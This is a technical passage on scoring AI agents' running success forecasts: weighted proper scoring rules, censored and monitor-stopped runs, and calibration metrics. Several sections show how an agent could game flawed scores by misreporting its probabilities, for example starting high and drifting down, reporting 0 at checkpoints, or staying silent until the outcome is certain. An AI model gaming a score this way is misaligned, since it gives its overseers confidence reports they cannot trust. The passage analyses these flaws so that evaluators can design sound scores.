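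Raghu and colleagues use a family of rules with two adjustable numbers, α and β, for their general definition. The weight on threshold c is c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). Setting both numbers to 1 gives half the Brier score, and the log score is the limit as both approach 0. With α = 2 and β = 4, the weight peaks at a threshold of 0.25, which matches the supervisor with the $40 task. Swapping the two numbers moves the peak to 0.75.

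Raghu and colleagues present Beta(2,4) as a way to emphasise overconfidence in runs that fail. But for extreme forecasts, their formulas penalise underconfidence more. A forecast of 1 on a run that fails has a loss of 1/60, while a forecast of 0 on a run that succeeds has a loss of 1/30. This follows from the thresholds, because a supervisor who continues at 0.25 has much less to lose from a failed run than from stopping a good one. An evaluator who worries most about false confidence should use Beta(4,2), which reverses the two penalties.

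The table shows the expected losses of the four forecasters under each rule, with both steps weighted equally. Both beta losses are multiplied by 30 so that the largest possible loss is 1, as it is for the Brier score.

| Forecaster | Brier | Log | Beta(2,4) | Beta(4,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.205 | 0.597 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Overreacting | 0.216 | 0.667 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| Constant | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
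| Optimistic | 0.410 | 1.204 | 0.250 | 0.447 |

The optimist's excess loss over the honest forecaster is nearly four times as large under Beta(4,2) as under Beta(2,4). Beta(2,4) is also lenient toward the agent's overconfident raw forecasts on τ²-bench. Their Brier loss was 2.2 times that of a constant forecast of the success rate (0.543 against 0.247), but their loss under Beta(2,4) was only 1.2 times the constant forecast's.

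Two proper rules can also rank imperfect forecasters differently, as *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) notes of weighted and unweighted versions of a rule. If the overreacting forecaster jumps to 0.99 or 0.01 instead of 0.95 or 0.05, its second forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.196, still better than the constant forecaster's 0.25, but an expected log loss of 0.929, well above the constant forecaster's 0.693. On HotpotQA, the agent's raw stated confidence had a lower Brier loss than the average probability it gave to the tokens of its chosen action (0.356 against 0.398), but a higher log loss (2.64 against 2.52).

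An evaluator who knows how much harm each kind of wrong decision does should choose a rule that reflects it before seeing any results. If only one threshold matters, the loss from decisions made at that threshold is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one, because every forecast on the correct side of the threshold scores the same. If the harms aren't known, the Brier score is the sensible default for agents that tend to answer 0.95 or 1.00, because a few wrong answers of that kind can decide the whole comparison under the log score.

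### When the weights depend on the outcome

The proof treated w_t as a fixed number. Forecasting tournaments found out what happens when it isn't.

Tournament questions often stay open for months, and forecasters update their probabilities as news arrives. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averages each forecaster's Brier loss over the time until the question resolves. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that this average isn't proper. Take an event that has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen, in which case the question closes after a year. If it happens, the first two weeks are the whole of the average. If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who wants a good score should give much more thought to the first case, and the best opening forecast is

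(0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74.

The paper also considers a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question. It gives the best report as 99.86% because it enters 1% into the formula as 1 instead of 0.01. The correct figure is 88%, which is still far above the 1% chance.

Good Judgment already knew about the flaw. According to the paper, it said it had raised the matter during a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and that the other participants had voted against fixing it. It is less clear whether forecasters exploited the flaw. The paper cites a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the consensus started out suspiciously high, but a single question is too little evidence to tell.

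An agent's run, like a question that can close early, has a length that nobody knows at step 1. Raghu and colleagues scale the weights to add up to 1 within each run, using the run's actual length if it finished. Under equal weights, each step of a 5-step run gets 1/5 and each step of a 20-step run gets 1/20. If successful runs tend to be shorter, the first forecast carries more weight when the run succeeds.

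The effect on the best report is easy to derive. Let w be the weight that the current step will turn out to have. Given the prefix, the expected weighted Brier loss is E[w(F − Y)² | H_t]. Its derivative with respect to F is 2F·E[w | H_t] − 2E[wY | H_t], which is zero at

F* = E[wY | H_t] / E[w | H_t].

If w has the same average in successes and failures, it cancels and F* = q_t. Otherwise, the odds corresponding to F* equal the odds of success, q_t/(1 − q_t), multiplied by the average weight in successful runs divided by the average weight in failed ones. F* is the same for the log score and every other strictly proper rule. In effect, the best report is the success rate when each run counts in proportion to its weight.

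Suppose every success ends at step 5, every failure ends at step 20, and each is equally likely. With weights of 1/T, the best first report is

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.8.

The main schedule in the paper by Raghu and colleagues gives early steps more weight, on the grounds that early mistakes affect every later step. It sets w_t to 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)), so the first step gets 1/3 in a successful run and 2/21 in a failed one. The best first report is then 0.78. The next table shows all four schedules they tried, assuming that the agent learns nothing useful during the first five steps, so its true probability of success stays at 0.5 over those steps.

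| Schedule | Weight at step t | Best report at step 1 | Best report at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/T | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Falling linearly | 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)) | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Halving at each step | 2^(−t)/(1 − 2^(−T)) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Rising linearly | 2t/(T(T + 1)) | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Under the linearly falling schedule, the reports that score best over the first five steps are 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.47, a decline without any evidence to prompt it. An agent trained or selected on this score could learn to start high and drift down, which an honest sequence of forecasts cannot be expected to do.

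The gain from misreporting can be large. Suppose two forecasters both switch to 0 after step 5, when it becomes obvious that the run has failed. Until then, one honestly reports 0.5 and the other exaggerates, reporting 0.8. If the steps within each run are weighted equally, the honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.156 and the exaggerating one 0.100. If every step instead has a weight of 1/20 regardless of the run's length, the honest forecaster has the lower loss, 0.063 compared with 0.085.

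If failures are the shorter runs, perhaps because the agent crashes or gives up, the distortion goes the other way and the early reports that score best are too low. The usual baseline, a forecaster that gives the same number at every step, isn't affected, because each run's weights add up to 1 and the best constant number is still the overall success rate. The forecasters compared with this baseline still have an incentive to misreport their probabilities.

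### Whether the paper deals with this

The theorem of Raghu and colleagues requires weights set from outside, and a remark in their appendix limits it to runs of a fixed length. If the weight schedule depends on length, the theorem applies separately within each length. The remark fairly describes what the proof covers, but an agent scored across different lengths can still do better by misreporting. In the example, every run of length 5 succeeds and every run of length 20 fails, so the best forecasts within the two groups are 1 and 0. An agent at step 1 can't know which group its run belongs to. When the evaluator averages the groups together, the agent's best forecast is 0.8, although the true probability is 0.5.

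The appendix also repeats the main analyses under all four schedules. This shows how the scores change with the schedule, but it couldn't have exposed the problem, because all four schedules scale the weights by the length of the run. The Platt curves don't help either, because Raghu and colleagues fitted them with the same weights as the score. If those weights favour successes early in a run, they distort the curves in the same way.

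Their main finding is safe, because rescaling the τ²-bench confidences improved the log score by 5.67, far more than a modest link between length and outcome could produce. Narrower results are less secure. The rescaled confidences beat the constant baseline by only 0.008. Suppose that, at some step, the average weight were 1.2 times as high in successful runs as in failed ones. With a success rate of 0.44, the best report at that step without any knowledge of the run would be 0.485. Reporting that instead of 0.44 would improve the log score there by about 0.004, which is half the margin over the baseline.

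On the 163 WebShop runs that finished, the rescaled confidences beat the baseline by anywhere from 0.008 with halving weights to 0.048 with linearly rising weights. The margin may be larger with rising weights because later forecasts were better, or because that schedule has the largest distortion in the table above. The published averages can't separate the two explanations.

In the SWE-agent runs, length carried information about success. An evaluator can check for the problem by comparing the average weight of step 1 in successful and failed runs. If the two averages are close, the choice of schedule hardly matters for the first forecast, though later steps need the same check.

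### Selecting runs or steps in hindsight

The formula for F* also covers cases that don't look like weighting. An evaluator who examines only the failed runs, to see whether the agent gave any warning, has set w to 1 for failures and 0 for successes. The best report is then 0 at every step, so an agent that always gives itself no chance of success gets a perfect score.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the same trap in economics and weather forecasting, where forecasters get public attention only after a crash or a storm. They simulated one forecaster who knew everything that could be known and another who added a large constant to the same forecasts. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the first and 6.96 for the second. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

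Checkpoints at fixed fractions of a run have a similar effect. In the example with lengths of 5 and 20, suppose an evaluator scores the forecasts nearest to 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. These all fall before step 5 in the successful runs, and at steps 5, 10 and 15 in the failed runs. A forecast at step 5 therefore counts only if the run fails, so the agent scores best by reporting 0 there, even though the true probability of success may still be 0.5. Giving extra weight to the step where a run "went wrong" has the same flaw, because only someone who knows the ending can identify that step.

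### Weights that keep the score proper

The tournaments solved this by fixing the weights before the question opens. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired at a review this week and, failing that, a 5% chance at the end of the year. The honest forecast this week is therefore a 24% chance of being fired by the end of the year. On the site's scale, higher scores are better. If scores are averaged only until the question resolves, an honest forecaster expects +36, while one who says 99% this week expects +68. Metaculus instead averages over the whole planned period and counts any time after an early resolution as 0. The honest forecaster then expects +56 and the other +48.

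For an agent, the equivalent is to make the weight depend on the step number and not on the run's final length. The evaluator could give each step a weight of 1/B, where B is the step limit set before the run, and add no terms after the run ends. A run that stops at step 5 of 50 then contributes five terms with a weight of 0.02 each. Whether the run reaches step t depends on how it goes, but that is already settled when the agent makes its forecast at step t. The weight contains no information about what happens afterwards, so the proof still holds.

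More generally, the weight may depend on anything in the prefix. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) notes that in a sequential score, the scoring rule used at each step may also depend on earlier observations. An evaluator could therefore count a forecast double whenever the agent has just chosen to delete files or send a payment, as long as the rule for doing so was written down beforehand and doesn't depend on the forecast.

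The drawback is that long runs dominate the score. In the example, a failed run contributes 20 terms and a successful one five, so four-fifths of the scored forecasts come from failures. The imbalance was nearly as large on WebShop. There, 145 runs hit the 30-step limit and 163 finished, in 9.9 steps on average. The runs that hit the limit made up 47% of all runs but would supply 73% of the forecasts. An agent that learned to recognise runs that would fail only after step 15 could get a good total even if its early forecasts were useless.

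Weights that shrink with the step number reduce this problem. If each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, a 20-step run counts 2.1 times as much as a 5-step run instead of four times. If the weight halves at each step, the two count almost equally, but the first three steps then have seven-eighths of the weight, so the score barely reflects the rest of the run. No schedule avoids this trade-off. Giving every run the same total weight requires knowing its length, and using that knowledge distorts the forecasts if length is related to the outcome.

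Long and short tasks are easier to balance than long and short runs. If some tasks usually take 10 steps and others 200, the evaluator can divide the weights for each task by its average length in an earlier batch of runs. This keeps the long tasks from dominating the score, and the score stays proper because the divisor is fixed before the scored runs begin. Within a task, longer runs still count for more.

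Some evaluators add up the losses of all runs and divide by the total number of steps. This works for a large batch, because how any one run ends hardly affects the total number of steps. With only one run, it is the same as averaging over the run's own length, which is flawed, so small batches need a divisor chosen in advance. Evaluators also need a rule for missing forecasts. If they average only over the steps with forecasts, the agent can improve its score by staying silent until the outcome is nearly certain.

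The Brier score is a reasonable choice for most evaluations of agents, with weights that depend only on the step number and decline slowly enough that the steps where someone might act on a forecast still count. Publishing the loss at individual steps alongside the total shows whether a good score comes from early forecasts or from the late steps of a few long runs. Computing the score still requires an outcome for every run, and a run stopped at its step limit may not have one.

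## Scoring runs stopped before the outcome is known

Whether a stopped run has an outcome depends on what is being forecast. If the forecast is the probability that an agent will succeed within 100 steps, a run that reaches step 100 without a solution has failed, so Y = 0 and the ordinary score applies. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines success this way for a coding agent. Its success probability at step t is the chance of success in the remaining 100 − t steps.

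If the question is whether the agent would eventually succeed, the same stop leaves the outcome unknown, and statisticians call the run censored. The HotpotQA runs that hit their seven-step limit were censored, since about a quarter of their continuations succeeded.

A monitor can also stop a run because it predicts failure. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes one that bases this decision on the agent's internal activations. These runs have no known outcome either, and the reason for stopping them is closely tied to what the outcome would have been.

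### Dropping unfinished runs

The simplest way to handle a run with no known outcome is to leave it out. Suppose 100 runs look the same at step 1. Before the step limit, 40 succeed and 20 fail. The other 40 reach the limit unfinished, and 10 of them would succeed if they could continue. At step 1, the true probability of eventual success is therefore 0.5.

Dropping the unfinished runs makes a forecast of 0.67 score better than the honest forecast of 0.5. Among the 60 finished runs, 40 succeeded, so on those runs the forecast of 0.67 has a Brier loss of 0.222 and the honest forecast has a loss of 0.25. If all 100 runs could continue to the end, the honest forecast would still have a loss of 0.25, but the forecast of 0.67 would have a loss of 0.278.

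Scoring only the runs that finish before the limit also weights runs by their outcome. Eventual successes finish before the limit 80% of the time and eventual failures 40% of the time, so excluding the unfinished runs raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 2:1.

### Replacing the missing outcome with a probability

Raghu and colleagues keep the stopped runs and replace the missing outcome with a mixture. If a run stops at step Z, the loss for its forecast at step t is

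q_Z S(F_t, 1) + (1 − q_Z) S(F_t, 0),

where q_Z is the true continuation probability at the stopping point. Finished runs keep their ordinary loss. In the example q_Z is 0.25 for each stopped run, so a forecast of 0.67 has a loss of 0.25 × 0.11 + 0.75 × 0.44 = 0.36 on each of them. Its average over all 100 runs is 0.278, exactly what it would have been with every outcome known.

We can score a forecast from step 1 against a probability from step 30 because q has no predictable drift. At step 1, the expected value of q_Z is q_1, so the forecaster still does best by reporting q_1. The score covers only the steps that took place.

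The method assumes that, among runs of the same task, the limit is independent of how long a run would take to reach its outcome. A step limit that the evaluator fixes in advance meets this condition. The method also assumes that the stop itself gives no information about the outcome beyond what is in the full record up to that point. This second assumption would fail if an operator killed a run after noticing that a server the agent would need had gone down, because the record would not show the problem.

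The evaluator also needs a value for q_Z, and the most direct way to get one is to continue the stopped run. Raghu and colleagues show that the score stays proper as long as the estimate of q_Z is right on average, given the prefix at each scored step. Continuing each stopped run once is therefore enough for an unbiased score, although more continuations make it less noisy.

A stopped run can't always be continued. Shen and colleagues replayed the commands of 94 coding runs and could reconstruct 70. The other 24 printed values that changed between replays. Where replay fails, Raghu and colleagues suggest training a separate model on runs with known outcomes to estimate q_Z.

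That model has to be separate from the forecaster under evaluation. If the agent's last forecast served as q_Z, an agent that always forecast 1 would have no loss on stopped runs. Statisticians have found the same problem in survival analysis, which deals with the time until an event such as death. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that its version of the Brier score is proper if the mixture weights are correct. In simulations in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026), scores that took such weights from the forecast itself sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

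### Counting every stopped run as a failure

Raghu and colleagues set q_Z to zero when they have no estimate of it. In the example, this counts the 40 stopped runs as failures, which leaves 40 successes in 100. The best forecast is now 0.4, which has a loss of 0.24, while the honest forecast of 0.5 still has a loss of 0.25.

The figure of 0.4 is the probability that the agent succeeds before the limit. Raghu and colleagues prove that the shortcut always rewards this forecast. The shortcut is therefore exactly right when reaching the limit counts as failure by definition. When the question is about eventual success, an agent that answers it honestly will score worse than one that forecasts the probability of succeeding before the limit.

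The shortcut was tested on finished runs by hiding their known outcomes. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, 84% of the runs had succeeded. Hiding the outcomes of three-quarters of the runs raised the log loss of the agent's rescaled confidences from 0.42 to 1.09, even though the forecasts did not change.

### The WebShop experiment

On the 163 WebShop runs that finished, the agent's rescaled confidences had a log loss of 0.816. When Raghu and colleagues added the 145 runs stopped at the step limit and counted them as failures, the loss fell by 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188) to 0.657. They attribute the drop to the scoring method, not to better performance. We can also learn very little about the agent's forecasts from the drop, because the loss for a constant forecast fell slightly more, by 0.162.

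The published losses of that constant forecast help explain the drop. They imply that 118 of the 163 finished runs succeeded and that the constant was 118/308 = 0.38, which already counts the stopped runs as failures. Because 72% of the finished runs succeeded, a forecast of 0.38 has a loss of 0.828 on them, worse than the 0.693 for always forecasting 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.72 would have had a loss of 0.589 on the finished runs and 0.918 on all 308, so adding the stopped runs would have raised the loss. The direction of the change therefore depends on which runs the evaluator used to set the level of the forecasts.

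The gap between the agent and the baseline is more informative. The agent led by 0.012 on the finished runs and by 0.009 with the stopped runs included. With weights that halve at each step, including the stopped runs turned a lead of 0.008 into a deficit of 0.0025. On either set of runs, the agent's confidence was barely more useful than a constant forecast.

These figures leave out the 192 runs that ended in malformed output, because such endings violate the method's assumptions. But for someone who wanted a product bought, those runs failed. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 38% to 24%.

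### Checking the shortcut with continued runs

Raghu and colleagues did not continue the stopped WebShop runs, so the exact score for those runs is unknown, but they computed it for the 87 HotpotQA runs whose continuations they used to estimate q_Z. The table shows the log losses.

| Forecast | Shortcut (q_Z = 0) | Exact score, q_Z from continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 1.925 | 1.287 |
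| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.469 | 0.574 |
| Confidence from token entropy, rescaled | 0.437 | 0.598 |
| Constant success rate | 0.596 | 0.645 |

The shortcut scores forecasts below 0.5 too favorably and those above it too harshly, because it ignores the continuations that succeeded. For the rescaled confidences, the error was 0.105 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.148). Some continuations never reached an outcome, but the error was still 0.101 when all of them were counted as failures and 0.158 when all were counted as successes.

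An error of this size can change conclusions. The rescaled stated confidences beat the constant forecast by 0.127 under the shortcut, but by only 0.071 under the exact score. The entropy signal ranked first under the shortcut, but stated confidence was ahead of it by 0.024 under the exact score, a gap that could be chance on 87 runs.

### Weighting the runs that finished

An evaluator who can't continue the stopped runs can instead give some finished runs extra weight to represent them, a method called inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. A finished run counts 1/G times, where G is the probability that a run like it reaches its outcome before being cut off. Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* that long cases are more likely to be cut off, so a sample that excludes cut-off cases contains too many short ones.

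Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin to give each of 100 runs a limit of either 20 or 60 steps. Fifty runs need 10 steps, and 40 of them succeed. The other fifty need 40 steps, and 10 of them would succeed if allowed to finish. The true success rate is therefore 0.5. All the short runs finish, but on average only 25 of the long runs get the higher limit and finish, and 5 of those succeed. With these averages, the success rate among finished runs is 45/75 = 0.6.

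A short run is certain to finish, so its weight is 1. A long run has an even chance of getting the higher limit, so its weight is 2. The weighted success rate is

(40 × 1 + 5 × 2)/(50 × 1 + 25 × 2) = 0.5.

The same weights correct the Brier loss. Without them, a constant forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24, lower than the 0.25 for the honest forecast of 0.5. Weighting raises the loss for 0.6 to 0.26 and leaves the loss for 0.5 at 0.25.

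This method needs some variation in the limits, and most benchmarks give every run the same one. If every run gets 20 steps, no run that needs more than 20 finishes, so G is zero for all the long runs and there are no finished ones to weight up. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) shows that when the limits are fixed and known, exact weighting amounts to dropping the unfinished cases. The paper also reports a related problem in data on customers leaving a music streaming service. A model trained without the censored customers should have overestimated how many would leave, but it got better weighted scores at long horizons than a model that handled censoring properly.

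An evaluator can avoid this by giving a random tenth of the runs the 60-step limit and counting each finished long run ten times. The evaluator still learns nothing about runs that need more than 60 steps, because the data identify outcomes only up to the longest possible cutoff, as Jonkers and colleagues show.

Medical researchers usually have to estimate G, and a wrong estimate biases the score. The standard method gives every patient the same G at a given time. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that this estimate can be wrong however large the sample, if dropping out is related to the event. An evaluator who assigns step limits at random knows G exactly. If hard tasks get tighter limits than easy ones, the evaluator has to compute G separately for each group.

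### When a monitor stops the run

A monitor that ends unpromising runs violates the assumption that the cutoff is unrelated to how the run would have gone. Two runs of the same task can then stop at different times because one is going worse.

The assumption about the record may still hold. If the monitor uses only the run's record, the stop can be predicted from that record and adds no information. Restarting the stopped runs with the monitor switched off would then give a valid q_Z. Without restarts, the data contain no outcomes for flagged runs. Weighting fails because G is zero for all of them, and a model of q_Z has no outcomes to learn from for these runs.

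Counting these runs as failures is even worse, because it makes every alarm correct by definition. Suppose a monitor follows 1,000 runs. It forecasts a 0.7 chance of success for 600 of them and lets them finish, and 420 (70%) succeed. It forecasts a 0.1 chance for the other 400 and stops them, although 120 (30%) would have succeeded. The monitor's forecasts are well calibrated for the runs it lets finish but far too low for the runs it stops.

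Now suppose a random tenth of the 400 flagged runs, or 40 runs, continue. On average, 12 of them succeed. Each continued run represents ten flagged runs, which gives an estimate of 120 successes among the 400.

| Treatment of the 400 flagged runs | Brier loss over the scored runs |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 0.130 |
| Drop them | 0.210 |
| Let a random 10% continue and count each ten times | 0.226 on average |
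| Let all of them continue | 0.226 |

The estimate from the random tenth has a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to rule out 0.130.

The payments company Stripe has used this method for its fraud detection. Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that when Stripe blocks a suspicious payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. In his illustration, the model flags 100,000 payments and Stripe lets a random 5,000 of them through. Of these, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so an estimated 20 × 4,000 = 80,000 of all the flagged payments are fraudulent. The model misses another 10,000 fraudulent payments, so it catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

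Letting fraud through is expensive, so Manapat recommends allowing more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with extreme scores. Each allowed payment then gets a weight of one over its probability of being allowed. A supervisor of agents could likewise continue a fifth of the runs just below the stopping threshold and one in fifty of those with forecasts near zero, giving them weights of 5 and 50 respectively. Every flagged run must have some chance of continuing, and the supervisor must record that probability when making the decision. A flagged run that might cause damage could continue in a copy of the environment.

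Small random shares can give very unstable results. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests, because patients with a negative result often don't get the definitive examination. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, call the resulting error partial verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study and varied the number of cases that the test missed but the examination found from 0 to 4. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. With agents, the corresponding cases are flagged runs that would have succeeded. If the random share contains only two or three of them, one more or one fewer can noticeably change the score.

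Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing a monitor on recorded runs that no monitor has stopped. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated where different stopping rules would have ended 147,002 completed coding runs. They knew how each run turned out, including successes that a rule would have cut short. If the agent or its tasks change once a monitor is in use, those outcomes may no longer apply, and the random share becomes the only source of new outcomes for flagged runs.

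## Separating calibration, discrimination and base rates at each stage

A Brier loss of 0.20 is good on tasks where half the runs succeed, because always forecasting 0.5 would give 0.25, but bad where one run in ten succeeds, because always forecasting 0.1 would give 0.09. Rescaling the forecasts can fix a poor score if the forecaster recognises which runs are in trouble but gives them the wrong probabilities. It won't help if the forecaster can't tell the runs apart.

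### Splitting the Brier score

The split of the Brier loss introduced earlier goes back to Murphy in 1973. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes it as

Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Let π(F) be the success rate among runs that received the forecast F, and let π̄ be the overall success rate. Then

- reliability is the average of (F − π(F))²,
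- resolution is the average of (π(F) − π̄)²,
- uncertainty is π̄(1 − π̄).

The reliability term, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The uncertainty term is the loss of a forecaster who always states the overall success rate.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the split in two steps. First, among runs with the same forecast F, the average squared error is the variance of their outcomes plus the squared gap between F and their success rate, π(F). Averaged over all forecasts, the squared gaps give the reliability term. Second, the total variance of the outcomes, π̄(1 − π̄), is the uncertainty term. It equals the average variance within these groups plus the variance of the groups' success rates, which is the resolution term. The average variance within groups is therefore uncertainty minus resolution.

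In the running example, a run's chance of success starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2 after one step. At the second forecast, uncertainty is 0.25 for all four forecasters, but they differ as follows.

| Forecaster | Second forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Overreacting | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
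| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Optimistic | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The honest and overreacting forecasters have the same AUROC because they rank the runs in the same order. Both gave their higher forecast to 80% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones. If we pair each successful run with each failed one, the successful run ranks higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Replacing the overreacting forecaster's 0.95 with 0.8 and its 0.05 with 0.2 would make its forecasts the same as the honest one's. No such replacement would improve the constant forecaster, whose ECE is already zero.

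At the first forecast, none of the four forecasters has any evidence, so resolution is zero for all of them. Computing the split separately at each step shows when useful evidence arrived, which here was between the first and second forecasts. The optimist's reliability term is 0.16 at both steps, which reflects miscalibration unrelated to the evidence.

*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) explains the Brier skill score, which equals 1 − Brier loss/uncertainty. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always forecasting the overall success rate. The honest forecaster scores 36%, the overreacting one 27% and the optimist −64%.

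Skill is positive only if resolution exceeds the reliability term, and a single kind of mistake can be enough to make it negative. Siegert gives the example of an event whose probability is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The forecaster states the correct probability in the first five cases but states 1 in the last. Resolution is 0.029 and the reliability term is 0.034, so always forecasting the base rate of 0.3 would have scored better. An agent that is well calibrated except when it is certain could also score worse than the base rate.

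*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every strictly proper score. Under the log score, the evidence in the running example can improve the score by 0.193, but the overreacting forecaster loses 0.140 of that, about 73%, by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, it loses only a quarter of the improvement.

Small samples make reliability and resolution look too large, because success rates in small groups vary by chance. Siegert describes a correction by Ferro and Fricker. For the twenty runs with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4 in the opening section, the correction lowers the reliability term from 0.045 to 0.018 and the resolution term from 0.01 to −0.004. True resolution can't be negative, so those runs provide no evidence that the forecasts separated successes from failures.

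### What ECE and AUROC miss

Raghu and colleagues prove that trajectory ECE, which first reduces each run's forecasts to one number, does not measure resolution any more than ordinary ECE does. They start with honest forecasts and replace each one with the average of its bin. ECE stays at zero, but the forecasts no longer distinguish between runs in the same bin. With ten bins, runs with a 91% and a 99% chance of success share a bin. If both kinds are equally common, a forecaster who states 0.95 for all of them has an ECE of zero, although one kind fails nine times as often as the other.

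If the evaluator averages the forecasts within each run, trajectory ECE penalises honest forecasts. In the running example, it is 0.15 for the honest forecaster, 0.075 for the overreacting one and zero for the constant one. Scoring each forecast separately with Brier loss reverses this ranking. Real agents can also have a very low ECE but very little discrimination. On τ²-bench, the agent's last stated confidence had a trajectory ECE of 0.001 after rescaling, but its AUROC was only 0.534.

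AUROC has the opposite weakness. Raghu and colleagues rescaled the agent's stated confidences on three benchmarks and compared the results with a constant forecast equal to the success rate.

| Benchmark | Runs | AUROC, raw → rescaled | Log loss, raw | Log loss, rescaled | Log loss, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2,229 | 0.701 → 0.709 | 0.569 | 0.425 | 0.436 |
| τ²-bench | 201 | 0.623 → 0.611 | 6.351 | 0.679 | 0.687 |
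| HotpotQA | 1,529 | 0.556 → 0.544 | 2.642 | 0.677 | 0.679 |

On τ²-bench, rescaling changed AUROC by about 0.3 standard errors and the log score by about 43. AUROC changed only because the researchers fitted a separate curve to each half of the runs, which can change the order of runs from different halves. In a second test, they fixed the ranking of the τ²-bench runs and scored five versions of the probabilities: unchanged, squared, square-rooted, compressed into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and rescaled with the fitted curves. AUROC was therefore identical in all five cases, while the log losses differed by up to 5.7.

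Raghu, Pandey and Pandey conclude in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent's confidences can look acceptable on standard measures while being badly wrong as probabilities. That is true of AUROC, but ECE would have revealed the problem in this case, since the raw τ²-bench confidences had a trajectory ECE of 0.537.

### Gaming a score that uses one number per run

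Averaging a run's forecasts before scoring them rewards exaggeration, as in the earlier example. Scoring the lowest forecast instead rewards opening with a forecast of 1. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a run whose chance of success starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 or 0.3. If it rises to 0.7, the honest forecaster's lowest forecast is the opening 0.5. A forecaster who opened with 1 and then reported honestly has a lowest forecast of 0.7, which is correct, so their expected Brier loss is 0.04 lower.

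The choice of summary can also determine whether an agent appears to have any skill. On StrategyQA, the raw confidences had a Brier loss of 0.128 when Raghu and colleagues used the last one in each run, 0.138 when they used a plain average and 0.235 when they used the minimum. Only the last confidence beat the constant forecast, which had a loss of 0.133.

### Baselines a forecaster should beat

Forecasts should at least beat a constant forecast of the average success rate, and stated confidences barely do. After rescaling, their Brier skill relative to that constant was about 4% on StrategyQA, 2% on τ²-bench and less than 1% on HotpotQA. The constant had a slight advantage because Raghu and colleagues set it to the success rate of the runs they were scoring, whereas a supervisor would have to estimate that rate from earlier runs.

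A harder baseline uses what is known about the task before the run begins. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrow a model from educational testing in which each agent has an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. The probability of success is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)).

For a new task, they predict β from the issue text, the code repository, the reference solution and the tests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.841 for this method on new SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 0.786 when it uses only the problem statement. The lower figure is the fairer comparison for a running forecast, because a supervisor usually has no reference solution. It is still higher than any AUROC in the table of stated confidences above, though the tasks differ.

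If other attempts at the same task exist, their success rate is a simpler baseline. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested it on 6,727 runs from LiveClawBench, a benchmark with tasks from ten domains. Each of 17 models attempted each task about three times. One forecaster used only the outcomes of the same model's other attempts at the task, another used only the current run, and a third used both.

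| Information used | Brier loss | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other attempts at the task | 0.103 | 0.350 | 0.894 |
| Current run | 0.211 | 0.606 | 0.726 |
| Both | 0.103 | 0.340 | 0.923 |

About 42% of the runs succeeded, so a constant forecast at that rate would have a Brier loss of about 0.243. Knowing the outcomes of roughly two other attempts gives a skill of 58%, while reading the whole current run gives 13%. Adding the current run to the other attempts improved the ranking but raised the Brier loss by 0.0007.

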